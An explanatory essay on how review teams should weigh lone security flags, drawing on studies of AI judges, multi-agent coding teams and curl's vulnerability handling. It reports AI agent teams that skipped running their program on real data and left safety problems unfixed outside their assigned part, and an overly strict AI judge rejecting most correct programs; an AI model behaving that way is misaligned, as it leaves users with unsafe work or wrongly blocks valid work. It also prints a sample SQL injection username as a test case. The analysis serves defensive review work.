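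In code review, a flag from only one reviewer is an obvious candidate for the specialist to check. If the specialist confirms it, the team learns that one reviewer recognised the flaw and the others missed it. The method needs someone who can give the right answer, although anyone can test the login function by trying the malicious username.

Checking only flagged answers, however, would show how often a reviewer's flags are right but not how many flaws the reviewer misses. Someone who flags only the most obvious injection would have a perfect record. The team should therefore also check some answers that nobody flagged.

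The researchers distinguish several kinds of unreliable worker, including "uniform spammers", who give the same answer to everything. A conscientious reviewer who can't see a certain flaw would look just like a uniform spammer on a test of that flaw. Dismissing that reviewer would be unfair, because they may be excellent at finding other problems.

### Track records and credentials

If the team already has a record of confirmed flags, using it takes less work than running a test. The record should count confirmed flags and false alarms separately for each kind of flaw. Counting reviews instead would be a mistake, since Chromium OS reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a security defect. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler point out that records are hard to keep for anonymous workers and that past tasks may differ from the current one. Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders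 for reporting vulnerabilities, keep reputation scores for a similar purpose.

New reviewers have no record, so a team may have to start with their background. *The wisdom of minority* (2014) introduced a method for finding characteristics, such as education or field of study, that correlate with better work on a particular task. The organisers can then recruit more people with those characteristics before spending money on their answers. In the paper's experiments, this significantly improved accuracy for the same budget.

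The relevant experience for security review is probably quite specific, like that of the bank employee who noticed the error log flaw without a hint. The 2013 experiment with 30 developers found that general programming experience is a weaker guide. A team also shouldn't rely on people's ratings of their own expertise. In Rutchick and colleagues' election study, majority voting was slightly less accurate among self-rated experts than among all participants.

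A credential is best used to decide whom to test first. Giving everyone a long test on access control would be wasteful when a few people have already fixed such flaws. Those people still need the test, because some of them may know only one framework.

### Matching reviewers to topics

Expertise in code review is narrow, so assigning reviewers by a single score can put the wrong person on a task. Here are invented results for three reviewers who each took a test with ten flaws of each kind.

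| Reviewer | Injection | Access control | Keyboard access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web developer | 9 | 2 | 1 | 12 of 30 |
| Security specialist | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 of 30 |
| Accessibility specialist | 3 | 1 | 9 | 13 of 30 |

The security specialist has the highest total but would be the worst choice for reviewing a sign-in button. The accessibility specialist looks mediocre overall, yet is the only one likely to notice that keyboard users can't reach the button. The web developer would review the injectable login as well as the security specialist, who could review access control instead.

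A team has to match reviewers to the kinds of flaw they can recognise before the vote. If 5% of a large pool of reviewers can recognise a certain flaw, a panel of five picked at random has only a 23% chance of including at least one of them. In the other 77% of cases, nobody on the panel can recognise the flaw, so no weighting of the votes can recover the warning. If the team instead assigns one reviewer who has caught 90% of such flaws in testing, that reviewer will usually flag it.

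A team can use the request and the code to make a first match between a program and its reviewers. A program that queries a database needs someone who knows injection attacks, one that shows private records needs someone who knows access control, and one with a form needs someone who can use it without a mouse. Many programs need more than one of these reviewers.

This works only for risks that the team thinks of in advance. A request for a simple search box might go to an injection specialist, who would confirm that the query is safe but overlook a search pattern that can tie up the server. It therefore makes sense to send a random sample of answers to specialists who wouldn't normally see them. If they keep finding flaws that the assigned reviewers missed, the team should change how it assigns reviewers.

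## How many objections should be enough to block an answer?

One specific flag should usually be enough to hold an answer back until somebody checks it, but rarely enough to reject it outright. The right number of flags depends on how likely they are to be correct and how much worse it is to miss a flaw than to raise a false alarm. A majority vote requires more than half regardless of either factor. A veto rule lets a team reject an answer on fewer flags than a majority, and set that number to suit the risk.

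### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Let p be the probability that an answer is flawed, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting on a flag is a mistake only if the answer is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Ignoring the flag is a mistake only if the answer is flawed, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

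p > F / (F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the team should accept the more likely label. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 10%.

In the earlier Bayesian example, when one expert alone raised a flag, the probability of a flaw was 30% (29.6% before rounding), so "no flaw" was the more likely label. By the cost rule, acting on that flag is right once a miss is about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a flaw that lets anyone log in as the administrator is easily that much worse.

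Nobody can say exactly how much harm a vulnerability will do, but the decision rarely depends on an exact figure. If the bar is 2.4, the decision is the same whether a miss is 50 or 500 times as harmful as a false alarm. The harm varies by kind of flaw and by product, so a flaw that lets someone forge a log entry in a recipe collection shouldn't have the same threshold as one that lets someone steal a bank's database.

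### One flag, two or three

Suppose five reviewers check 1,000 answers, 50 of which are flawed. Each reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.21, like the developers who reviewed the holiday program. Suppose also that each has a specificity of 0.98, which that experiment didn't measure, and that they make mistakes independently.

| Flags needed to act | Flaws caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Chance of a flaw with exactly this many flags | Acting on those answers pays if a miss costs more than |
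|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (act on every answer) | 50 | 950 | 1.8% | 56 false alarms |
| One | 35 | 91 | 19% | 4.3 false alarms |
| Two | 14 | 4 | 75% | 0.33 false alarms |
| Three (a majority) | 3 | almost none | 98% | 0.03 false alarms |

The majority rule makes sense here only if a miss is less than a third as harmful as a false alarm, which is hard to imagine for a vulnerability. Requiring two flags to block an answer suits minor flaws, and requiring one suits serious ones. If a miss is more than 56 times as harmful as a false alarm, the team should check every answer, including those that nobody flagged.

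Lowering the threshold from two flags to one would block 108 more answers, of which only 19% are flawed. A team could easily set the threshold wrongly by looking only at the total for all 126 answers with at least one flag, of which 35 (about 28%) are flawed. That total includes 18 answers with two or more flags, which a two-flag rule would already block.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed specificity. If it were 0.90, the one-flag rule would raise 389 false alarms instead of 91. Only 6% of the answers with exactly one flag would be flawed, and a miss would have to be about 15 times as bad as a false alarm to justify blocking them. Before a team adopts a one-flag rule, it needs to know how often its reviewers flag sound code.

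### Why a flag should trigger a check

If flagged answers were rejected automatically, the one-flag rule would discard 91 sound answers to stop 35 flawed ones. A false alarm does much less harm if it only triggers a check, so fewer objections should be enough to act.

Suppose it takes an hour to replace a sound answer that the team has wrongly rejected, and ten minutes to check a flag. If a lone flag is 19% likely to be right, automatic rejection is worthwhile only if a missed flaw would cause more than about four hours and 20 minutes of work. A check takes ten minutes whether or not the flag is right, so it is worthwhile if a missed flaw would cause more than 10 / 0.19, or about 53, minutes of work. Checking all 126 flagged answers would take 21 hours and find 35 flaws, or one for every 36 minutes of checking. This assumes that the check is always right, which is realistic for the injectable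 login but less so for a subtle access control flaw.

The result of the check should then settle the question, because counting it as one more vote would waste most of its value. In the login example, if the team replaced one of the four votes for A with the result of trying the malicious username, A would still win three to two.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) measured this effect with seven AI judges who rated 3,241 programs as correct or incorrect. Replacing a randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of a partial test run could change the verdict only when the judges had split four to three, which happened for 16.2% of the programs. The replacement raised overall accuracy from 82.4% to 84.3%, while using the test result alone gave 87.6%. The tests had the advantage that they could never reject a correct program, because they were part of the full set of tests that defined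 correctness. A test that tries a specific attack can be almost as trustworthy when the attack succeeds, since an unauthorized user logging in as the administrator is strong evidence of a security flaw.

Checking a specific flag is also easier than searching for flaws. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system for checking mathematical solutions that separates the two jobs. One AI model looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller parts of it. Another classifies each proposed error as imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects a solution only if the second model confirms a serious error.

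They compared this with repeated voting on whole solutions, and allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. On problems from the Putnam competition, voting with the model gpt-oss-120b filtered out 38% of the invalid solutions, and the two-step system filtered out 70%. On research-level problems, the figures were 36% and 58%. The system hasn't been tested this way on vulnerabilities. Its division of labour suits them well, though, because "minor" is often the right verdict on a security flag, and a plain vote doesn't offer that option.

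### Veto rules with AI judges

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed test of a veto. Fourteen AI models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled all the feedback from six of the models and found that about 7.5% of it was invalid.

The researchers treat valid feedback as the positive class, so their true positive rate is the share of valid feedback that the judges accept, which corresponds to specificity in code review. Their true negative rate is the share of invalid feedback that the judges reject, which corresponds to sensitivity.

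Most of the individual judges had a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%, so they approved nearly all of the good feedback but also most of the bad. A majority vote had a true negative rate of 19.2%. A veto that required four of the 14 judges to reject raised the true negative rate to 30.9%, with a true positive rate of 95.5%, but it still let through more than two-thirds of the bad feedback.

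Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The table shows each method's largest error on any of the six labelled models. For the regression, it shows the average of the largest errors on models left out of the calibration.

| Method | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 |
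| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 |
| Four-vote veto, repaired data | 2.8 |
| Regression with five labelled models | 1.2 |

The repairs reduced the share of verdicts that were missing or in the wrong format from 9.7% to 3.5%. The majority rule accepted feedback only if eight judges called it valid, so every missing verdict counted against the feedback. The veto required four explicit rejections, so missing verdicts hardly affected it.

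The veto's error is only 2.8 points even though it misses most invalid feedback, in large part because its mistakes cancel out. At the reported rates, if 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, the veto would reject about 23 invalid pieces and 42 valid ones. The total of 65 rejections is close to the 75 that were invalid, but nearly two-thirds of the rejections are wrong. The veto is therefore much better for estimating a model's overall quality than for deciding which answers to block.

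The regression has the same limitation. It starts from a simple equation for how often a judge approves a model's output:

approval rate = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR).

Here g is the share of the model's output that is valid, and TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback. If it approves 94% of a new model's feedback, the equation gives g = 0.19 / 0.21, or about 90%. The researchers fit this equation to all the judges and models at once, using the human labels to keep the estimates realistic. This corrects for lenient judges, but it doesn't identify which feedback is invalid.

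Both methods need those labels. The regression's largest error was 15.8 points without any labels, but with one labelled model it matched the best veto. The veto needs labels because nobody could know in advance that four was the best number of votes. Labelling the feedback from five of the models took about 200 hours of work, although a team could label fewer items if it only wanted to choose a threshold.

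A threshold may also stop working when the judges change. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten recent models to compare answers with a known correct answer. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, but they tended to make different kinds of mistakes. The share of mistakes in which a model accepted a wrong answer varied by up to 56.1 percentage points between models, and more detailed prompts reduced that share by 28.9 points. Four votes from strict judges provide a different amount of evidence than four from lenient ones, so a team that replaces a judge or rewrites the prompt should test the threshold again.

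A low threshold is useful only if reviewers flag bad answers more often than good ones. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) tested a one-flag rule on real Python vulnerabilities. Four AI agents reviewed each program, one each for security, correctness, performance and style, and a warning from either the security or the correctness agent was enough to flag it. The rule flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable programs and 85.0% of the corrected versions. A weighted vote flagged 37.7% of the vulnerable programs and 35.3% of the corrected versions.

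Rajan argues that the one-flag rule is unsuitable for blocking code automatically but acceptable for security audits, because a miss is worse than a review. The cost rule doesn't support that conclusion on these figures. About half of the programs in the test were vulnerable, and so were about half of the flagged programs, so a flag didn't make a program more likely to be vulnerable. A team for which misses are that harmful should check all the code, and the flags wouldn't help it. The test was hard, though, because some corrected programs differed from the vulnerable ones by a single validation call. The agents might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary safe code.

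One way to limit false alarms is to let only a reviewer who has proven reliable block an answer alone. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) combines three models, one that reads the code as written and two that read diagrams of its structure. Majority voting improved accuracy by about 2% over the first model alone. Accepting a flag from either the first model or both of the others together improved it by about 5%, and also raised precision (the share of flags that were correct). A human panel could similarly let the tested security specialist flag an injection alone, but require at least two of the other reviewers to agree.

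How low to set the threshold also depends on how much checking a team can do. *SciLitBench* (2026) used panels of AI judges to find relevant papers for a literature review. With the threshold low enough to catch every relevant paper in the test, only 27.5% of the selected papers were relevant, but people still had about 90% less to read. Accepting a loss of up to 2% of the relevant papers raised the share of selected papers that were relevant to 41.1%. The first setting has almost the same share of correct flags as the one-flag rule for five reviewers, so a rule can still save a lot of work when most of its flags are wrong.

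### Flaws that no judge reports

A veto can preserve a warning only if a judge raises it. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, more than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so even a one-vote veto would have missed it. No voting rule can detect a flaw that nobody flags, because the votes are the same as for a sound answer.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines 27 cases in which panels of three AI judges ruled for or against a claim even though the evidence conflicted. In 13 of them, two judges outvoted one who had noticed the conflict. In the other 14, all three made the same mistake. Letting any one judge block an answer could therefore have prevented about half of these errors, but it could also have raised false alarms in other cases.

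Because of shared mistakes like these, Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Rewording the prompt made no real difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. By a rough estimate, ten people judging the same sentences were worth four to six independent votes.

Correlated errors matter more for a veto than for a majority, because a veto depends on at least one reviewer noticing the flaw. If the five reviewers' errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the one-flag rule would catch about 23 of the 50 flaws instead of 35, by the same rough calculation as for majority voting. Fifteen such reviewers would catch about 30, whereas fifteen independent reviewers would catch nearly all 50.

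Asking the same model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, chose the better of two answers 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Panels that mixed models from different developers also did worse than independent judges would have.

If a judge tends to be wrong about an item, taking more votes from it can make the result less accurate. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), one model usually misjudged a fifth of the requirements it checked in coding tasks. On those requirements, it was right 10.5% of the time with one vote, 4.4% with five and never with nine. The nine-vote figure is zero by definition, because the researchers used the same nine votes to decide which requirements the model usually got wrong. The decline from one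 vote to five is what Condorcet's theorem predicts for voters who are usually wrong.

A team that wants to catch more flaws should therefore add a different kind of reviewer before adding more of the same. A static scanner, a test that runs an attack, and a person who fixes access control flaws professionally will probably make different mistakes than a fifth language model would.

### Adjudication

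When a dispute has no quick test, the team can send it to a discussion or to a specialist. A study of eye disease shows that discussion can help even when all the reviewers are experts. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) asked three retina specialists to grade 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Each specialist first graded alone. The three then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

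Individually, the specialists had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases which that consensus graded as moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three found 88.1%. Only the discussion identified the remaining 25 of 210 cases (11.9%). It also cleared ten photographs that the majority had graded as moderate or worse.

The specialists attributed part of the improvement to going through the photographs together. They learned to recognise marks left by dust on the lens, which can look like tiny bulges in a blood vessel. They also found that the written definitions left some cases unclear, and agreed on more precise ones. A security team could do the same with a vague requirement such as "validate all input".

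The consensus came from the same three people, so the study can't show that it was always right. A persuasive specialist may have talked the others into a mistake. Discussion helped much less when students assessed web pages in pairs, but the retina specialists had more knowledge to pool, and each disagreement was about a visible detail they could re-examine. A code reviewer who names the line and the attack also gives the others something specific to examine.

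Adjudication is slow, and the researchers didn't attempt it for all of their roughly 1.7 million training photographs. They adjudicated a separate set of 3,737 and used it to choose between versions of an AI grader. The final version performed about as well as individual specialists. It also had more training data and sharper images than its predecessor, so the improvement can't be attributed to adjudication alone.

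For code, the obvious items to adjudicate are those that at least one reviewer flagged, which are 126 of the 1,000 in the example. The reviewers should record their flags before they talk, so that nobody drops a correct warning because the others seem unconcerned.

### Making one reviewer responsible

Even a flag that everyone accepts can fail if acting on it is nobody's job, as in the OpenSSL dispute over certificate authentication.

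Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a similar problem in teams of AI agents. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

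Teams usually caught fewer cases than a single agent using the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 35 for two other models, but small for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. They were also less likely to fix a problem they found, because the problem was often outside their assigned part.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, worked much better. Teams with a safety lead caught an average of 26 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams. When they also had a written safety specification, the gain was 32 points.

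The safety lead ran on the same model as its colleagues, so it had no extra expertise. Most of its effect came from more testing and fixing. A short instruction to look for security issues had a similar effect on human reviewers.

The evidence has limits. Catching more sepsis cases also meant treating more patients at greater cost, so the safety lead may partly have made the team more cautious. In another task, building a news recommender, a safety lead alone helped only some of the models, and combining it with a written specification worked more reliably. All five models came from Anthropic. The agents were also building software together, whereas reviewers judge answers that already exist.

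Still, the arrangement is easy to copy. A review team can name one person who must make sure every security flag is resolved and who can hold an answer until then. That person needs to know whom to ask, but doesn't have to be able to find every flaw. An accessibility lead could do the same for barriers that the security specialist wouldn't recognise.

### When reviewers misuse a veto

A veto gives a single reviewer a lot of power. A reviewer might call an answer insecure because they dislike its style, flag everything to look diligent, or try to sink a competitor's model in a ranking. An honest reviewer who is too strict can do the same damage. In the experiment by Shu, about 20% of the programs were incorrect, but the strictest of the seven judges rejected 52.6% of all the programs, and only 58.5% of its verdicts were right. If one vote had been enough to reject a program, all of that judge's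 rejections would have stood.

Requiring two flags would stop a lone abuser, but in the five-reviewer example it would also cut the flaws caught from 35 to 14. The two-flag rule also offers little protection against an AI judge that appears on the panel twice, because both copies will often raise the same false alarm.

Checking flags before acting on them is a better defence. If the check finds nothing, the original vote stands and the team has lost ten minutes. To make checking quick, the team can require each flag to include the line, the input an attacker would use and the harm that would follow. "This feels unsafe" would not be enough to hold an answer, although a specialist might still want to look into it. The requirement also discourages abuse, because a made-up attack takes effort to describe and fails when somebody tries it.

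The team can also restrict what a veto covers. A reviewer who has passed a test on injection flaws could block an answer over an injection flaw but not over its choice of colours. Matters of taste would stay in the ordinary vote, where a majority is a reasonable way to settle them.

Rewards need more care, because a heavy penalty for false alarms will silence honest reviewers who are unsure. Suppose a reviewer gains R points for a flag that the check confirms and loses L points for one that it doesn't. If they care only about points, they will flag an answer when their probability of being right exceeds

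L / (L + R).

The rule for weighing misses against false alarms also applies here, with the reward standing for the harm of a miss and the penalty for the harm of a false alarm. A team that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm can give nine points for a confirmed flag and deduct one for a false one. Reviewers should then speak up whenever they think the chance of a flaw is above 10%. If the team deducted nine points and gave one, reviewers would stay silent unless they were at least 90% sure, and most lone warnings would never reach the panel.

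Points can't prevent every abuse, since someone who wants a competitor to lose may not care about their own score. The team should use its record of confirmed flags to investigate anyone whose flags are rarely confirmed, but it shouldn't ignore their flags entirely, because a specialist in a rare flaw may have few confirmed flags. When flags arrive faster than anyone can check them, as happens to maintainers who receive floods of false vulnerability reports, the team can start with the ones where the probability of a flaw multiplied by the harm it would do is highest.

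## What can be learned from how vulnerability reports are handled?

One report is enough to establish a vulnerability in published software if somebody else can reproduce the flaw. Nobody votes on whether the report is true, and the reporter can appeal if the software's maker dismisses it. Preference datasets could treat flags in much the same way. The drawback is that somebody has to check the reports, and that work grew sharply in 2026 as AI models got better at finding flaws.

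Voting on vulnerability reports would have worked badly for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In 2026 its developers fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, and one of them had been in the code since March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. The people who had read that code without objecting would easily have outvoted whoever noticed the flaw.

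### From report to publication

Security professionals call the usual procedure coordinated vulnerability disclosure. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* defines it as gathering information from the people who find vulnerabilities, sharing it with those who need it, and telling the public about the flaws and their remedies. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988.

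Two international standards divide up the vendor's part of the work (the vendor is whoever makes or maintains the software). In standard 29147, ISO/IEC (2018) covers how vendors receive reports and publish remedies. In standard 30111, ISO/IEC (2019) covers how they investigate and repair the flaw in between. The whole procedure looks roughly like this:

1. The finder sends a report to the vendor or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
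2. The recipient tries to reproduce the flaw.
3. The recipient rates how severe it is.
4. The vendor writes a fix.
5. The vendor publishes the flaw and the fix, so that users know to update.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* puts checking a report's accuracy before acting on it. CERT/CC notes that if several organisations receive the same report, each may need to check it independently. They can do this without knowing how many other people noticed the flaw.

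One report to curl went through all five steps in a month. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, explains that Luna Tong at Anthropic used OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities, to find the flaw. A malicious server could interrupt an upload to make curl keep using memory it had already freed, and could then run its own code on the user's computer. Tong's report of September 15, 2026 included a packaged environment in which anyone could rerun the attack. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and released a fix on October 14, two weeks earlier than planned.

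The team rated the flaw "high" rather than "critical" because the attack works only under unusual conditions. For example, the victim has to upload a file of about 135 kilobytes to the malicious server, and most attempts would only crash curl. These conditions were a reason to lower the rating, but not to doubt that the flaw existed.

Stenberg asks every reporter for a reproducer, a script or program that triggers the flaw. Without one, the team has to write its own, because it needs a test for the fix anyway. Most people who report flaws to curl have never reported one before, and many use pseudonyms. Stenberg considers their experience and employer irrelevant. A reproducer works equally well whoever wrote it, while weighted voting needs some estimate of how reliable each reviewer is, even when the reviewer is a stranger.

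### When the vendor refuses or stays silent

A vendor that doesn't want to deal with a report can ignore it. To prevent this, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, gives the vendor 90 days before it publishes the details, as Schneier (2025) explains in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, the team allows another 30 days for users to install the fix.

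Since July 2025, Project Zero has also been testing an earlier announcement that names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, wanted the notices to alert companies that build the affected component into their own products. The notices leave out technical details and attack code, according to The Record. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team had reported on October 30, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

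Publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers, so a disclosure deadline is worthwhile only if it gets enough flaws fixed sooner. But a deadline does stop a vendor from rejecting a report just by ignoring it.

A vendor may also reply that there is no vulnerability. The reporter can then turn to the CVE Program, which maintains a public catalogue of vulnerabilities and gives each one an identifier. Hundreds of organisations can assign these identifiers, and many of them are vendors that do so for their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) limit what such a vendor can do with a report it dislikes:

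- If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses an identifier or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide whether it is a vulnerability.
- If the flaw isn't public yet and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the reporter can start a formal dispute.
- If the organisation responsible can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the problem.

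The rules also give more weight to a vendor's admission that its product has a vulnerability than to its denial. Other organisations should generally accept an admission, but someone else can overrule a denial. In the majority vote on the login function, by contrast, the single vote that the function is vulnerable loses.

In a dispute, both sides have to write down their reasons. Under the procedure that the CVE Program (2022) first published, the organisation responsible had three business days to acknowledge a dispute and normally five more to decide it. The losing side could then appeal to a higher level. If a valid objection to a published record didn't lead to a correction, the record got a "disputed" tag with an explanation. The program revised the procedure in July 2025 because many people found it opaque, according to *CVE Announce* (2025). The current rules keep the tag and the explanation.

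The CVE Board (2026), which oversees the CVE program, discussed a case in which a vendor at first dismissed a researcher's report. The vendor, which could assign its own identifiers, did not regard the problem as a vulnerability. A second organisation raised the case with MITRE, the nonprofit that handles many of these disputes, and after further discussion published a CVE record for the flaw.

The vendor's first answer was not final, but the minutes leave out the names and technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether the vendor had been careless or the case was just difficult. Board members agreed that clearer written reasons would probably prevent similar misunderstandings.

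According to MITRE, people dispute published records more often than they dispute whether to create a record. Some reporters probably give up before starting a dispute, and they are the people appeals are meant to help.

### A real bug that wasn't a vulnerability

Appeals can also confirm the vendor's decision. Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* describes how curl's developers handled a late 2025 report of a mistake in how curl compares a website's name with its security certificate. The mistake affected only names that begin with a dot, which the internet's address system doesn't allow, so an attacker would usually need access to the victim's computer or network. The developers fixed the bug in December and added tests, but refused to call it a vulnerability.

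The reporter appealed to MITRE, which contacted curl in February 2026 and asked for its reasons again in May and June. Curl's team gave much the same answer each time, and MITRE agreed with the team on June 24. The appeal took more than four months, even though the developers had already fixed the bug.

One reproducible report was enough to establish that the bug was real, and everyone involved accepted this. They disagreed about whether it mattered, and reproducing the bug could not settle that. Somebody had to make that judgement, give reasons and answer an appeal.

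A procedure that acts on reports from a single person will sometimes accept a mistaken one. In *CVE-2020-19909 possibly released without curl's authors ack (yet another NVD Critical)*, Stenberg (2023) complained about a CVE record for curl that he considered bogus. He couldn't find a public way to ask MITRE to reject it. The curl project later gained the authority to assign its own CVE identifiers, mainly to block such records.

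### Rating severity without counting heads

The most common severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a number from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 is the newest, but version 3.1 has a formula that is easier to follow. Suppose an administrator of the injectable login's website can read, change and delete everything. The two parts of its score are

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

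exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

The 0.56 is the value for high impact, and the formula uses it three times because the attack affects the secrecy, accuracy and availability of the data. The four decimals in the second line mean that the attack works over the internet, is simple, needs no account and needs no action by the victim. The total is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8.

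Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a score. In the version the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses, analysts work through a decision tree with four questions: whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control the flaw gives them, and how much harm it could do to essential services and the public. The possible decisions are "track" (fix it in the normal update cycle), "track*" (the same, but watch it closely), "attend" (fix it sooner) and "act" (fix it as soon as possible).

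An attacker can automate the injection against the login function and gain total control. We assume the potential harm is low for a recipe collection and high for a bank.

| | Recipe collection | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| SSVC, method well known but no attacks yet | Track | Attend |
| SSVC, attackers already using the flaw | Attend | Act |

CVSS has optional adjustments for an organisation's circumstances, but the public mostly sees the base score. In *How the CNA thing is working out*, Stenberg (2025) objects that nobody can choose one score for software used in every kind of product. Curl's developers rate flaws only as low, medium, high or critical. When they leave the CVSS field empty, somebody else fills it in, which Stenberg says is done "more or less by rolling dice".

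Neither scheme has an input for how many people noticed the flaw. The injection flaw the fifth reviewer found would score 9.8 even if the other four had missed it.

Whoever finds a flaw shouldn't have the final say on its severity, because finders tend to exaggerate. Stenberg calls it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. It would make sense for a preference dataset to record what an attacker can do and leave the final rating to whoever knows where the code will run. With only a severity score, users of the dataset couldn't distinguish a flaw in a bank's software from the same flaw in a recipe collection.

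### What checking the reports costs

Curl's developers stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026 after receiving many poor AI-written reports, though they had also received some very good ones. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai) quotes a news article saying that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg said that AI tools can find flaws other tools have missed.

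Curl also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to GitHub, where it keeps its code. Stenberg (2026) admits in *curl security moves again* that this was a mistake. The project returned to HackerOne on March 1, but without the rewards.

Ending the payments didn't reduce the number of reports. By May, curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, according to Stenberg's account in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). But the reports had become much better, and about 15% to 16% now described a confirmed vulnerability, according to the summary of Stenberg's figures in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). At that rate, the team still examines six or seven reports for each vulnerability it confirms.

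Better AI models seem to explain much of the improvement, because when Stenberg informally polled other developers, people from dozens of projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, reported the same trend. Removing the money probably also drove away some of the people who sent junk.

Stenberg says that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that AI models now often write good reproducers. They are much worse at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. The results of an OSS Scanner search that Anthropic sent to curl on November 5 show the difference. The email announced 45 vulnerabilities, which curl's developers classified as follows:

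| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 (11%) |
| Real bug but not a vulnerability | 36 (80%) |
| Not a bug | 3 (7%) |
| Completely wrong | 1 (2%) |

Of the 45 findings, 41 were real problems, but only five matched the email's description. Earlier in the year, about 43% of reports had turned out to be ordinary bugs. The two figures aren't fully comparable because curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

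The fix suggested in the completely wrong finding would have created the flaw that the finding described. In preference training, a team that accepted a reviewer's correction without checking it could similarly teach the model to prefer the vulnerable answer.

AI models have made it much cheaper to find and demonstrate flaws, but people still have to decide which ones matter. Curl's developers have tried several ways to cope:

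- They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. The maintainers felt much better, and no emergency arose. Stenberg acknowledged in early August that it was too soon to know whether attackers had benefited. A flaw as serious as the one Tong reported in September could have waited for weeks.
- Since October 26, they have handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that more people can help. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below "high". Attackers also get to see these flaws earlier, which is why the more serious ones stay private.
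- They now reject more reports of flaws that depend on bizarre combinations of settings. They considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but realised that reporters could appeal and get a CVE identifier from somebody else.

Reputation scores on bug bounty platforms can help a project decide whose reports to read first, but they are less useful for curl because most of its reporters are new to the project. Stenberg instead wants every report to begin with a short explanation written by a person. A reporter who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences probably doesn't understand it well enough to report it.

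### Applying the procedure to preference data

A team that collects preference data could handle the fifth reviewer's flag like this:

1. The reviewer names the defect (SQL injection), the line that builds the query, the username `admin' --` and the result, which is that anyone can log in as the administrator.
2. Somebody else tries that username on both answers.
3. If the attack works only on A, the test result overrides the four votes for A, and the dataset records B as the winner. If it works on both, the dataset marks both as vulnerable.
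4. Somebody other than the fifth reviewer rates the severity. The votes about style stay in a separate field.
5. If nobody has tested the flag by a set date, the team keeps the pair out of the training data until somebody does.
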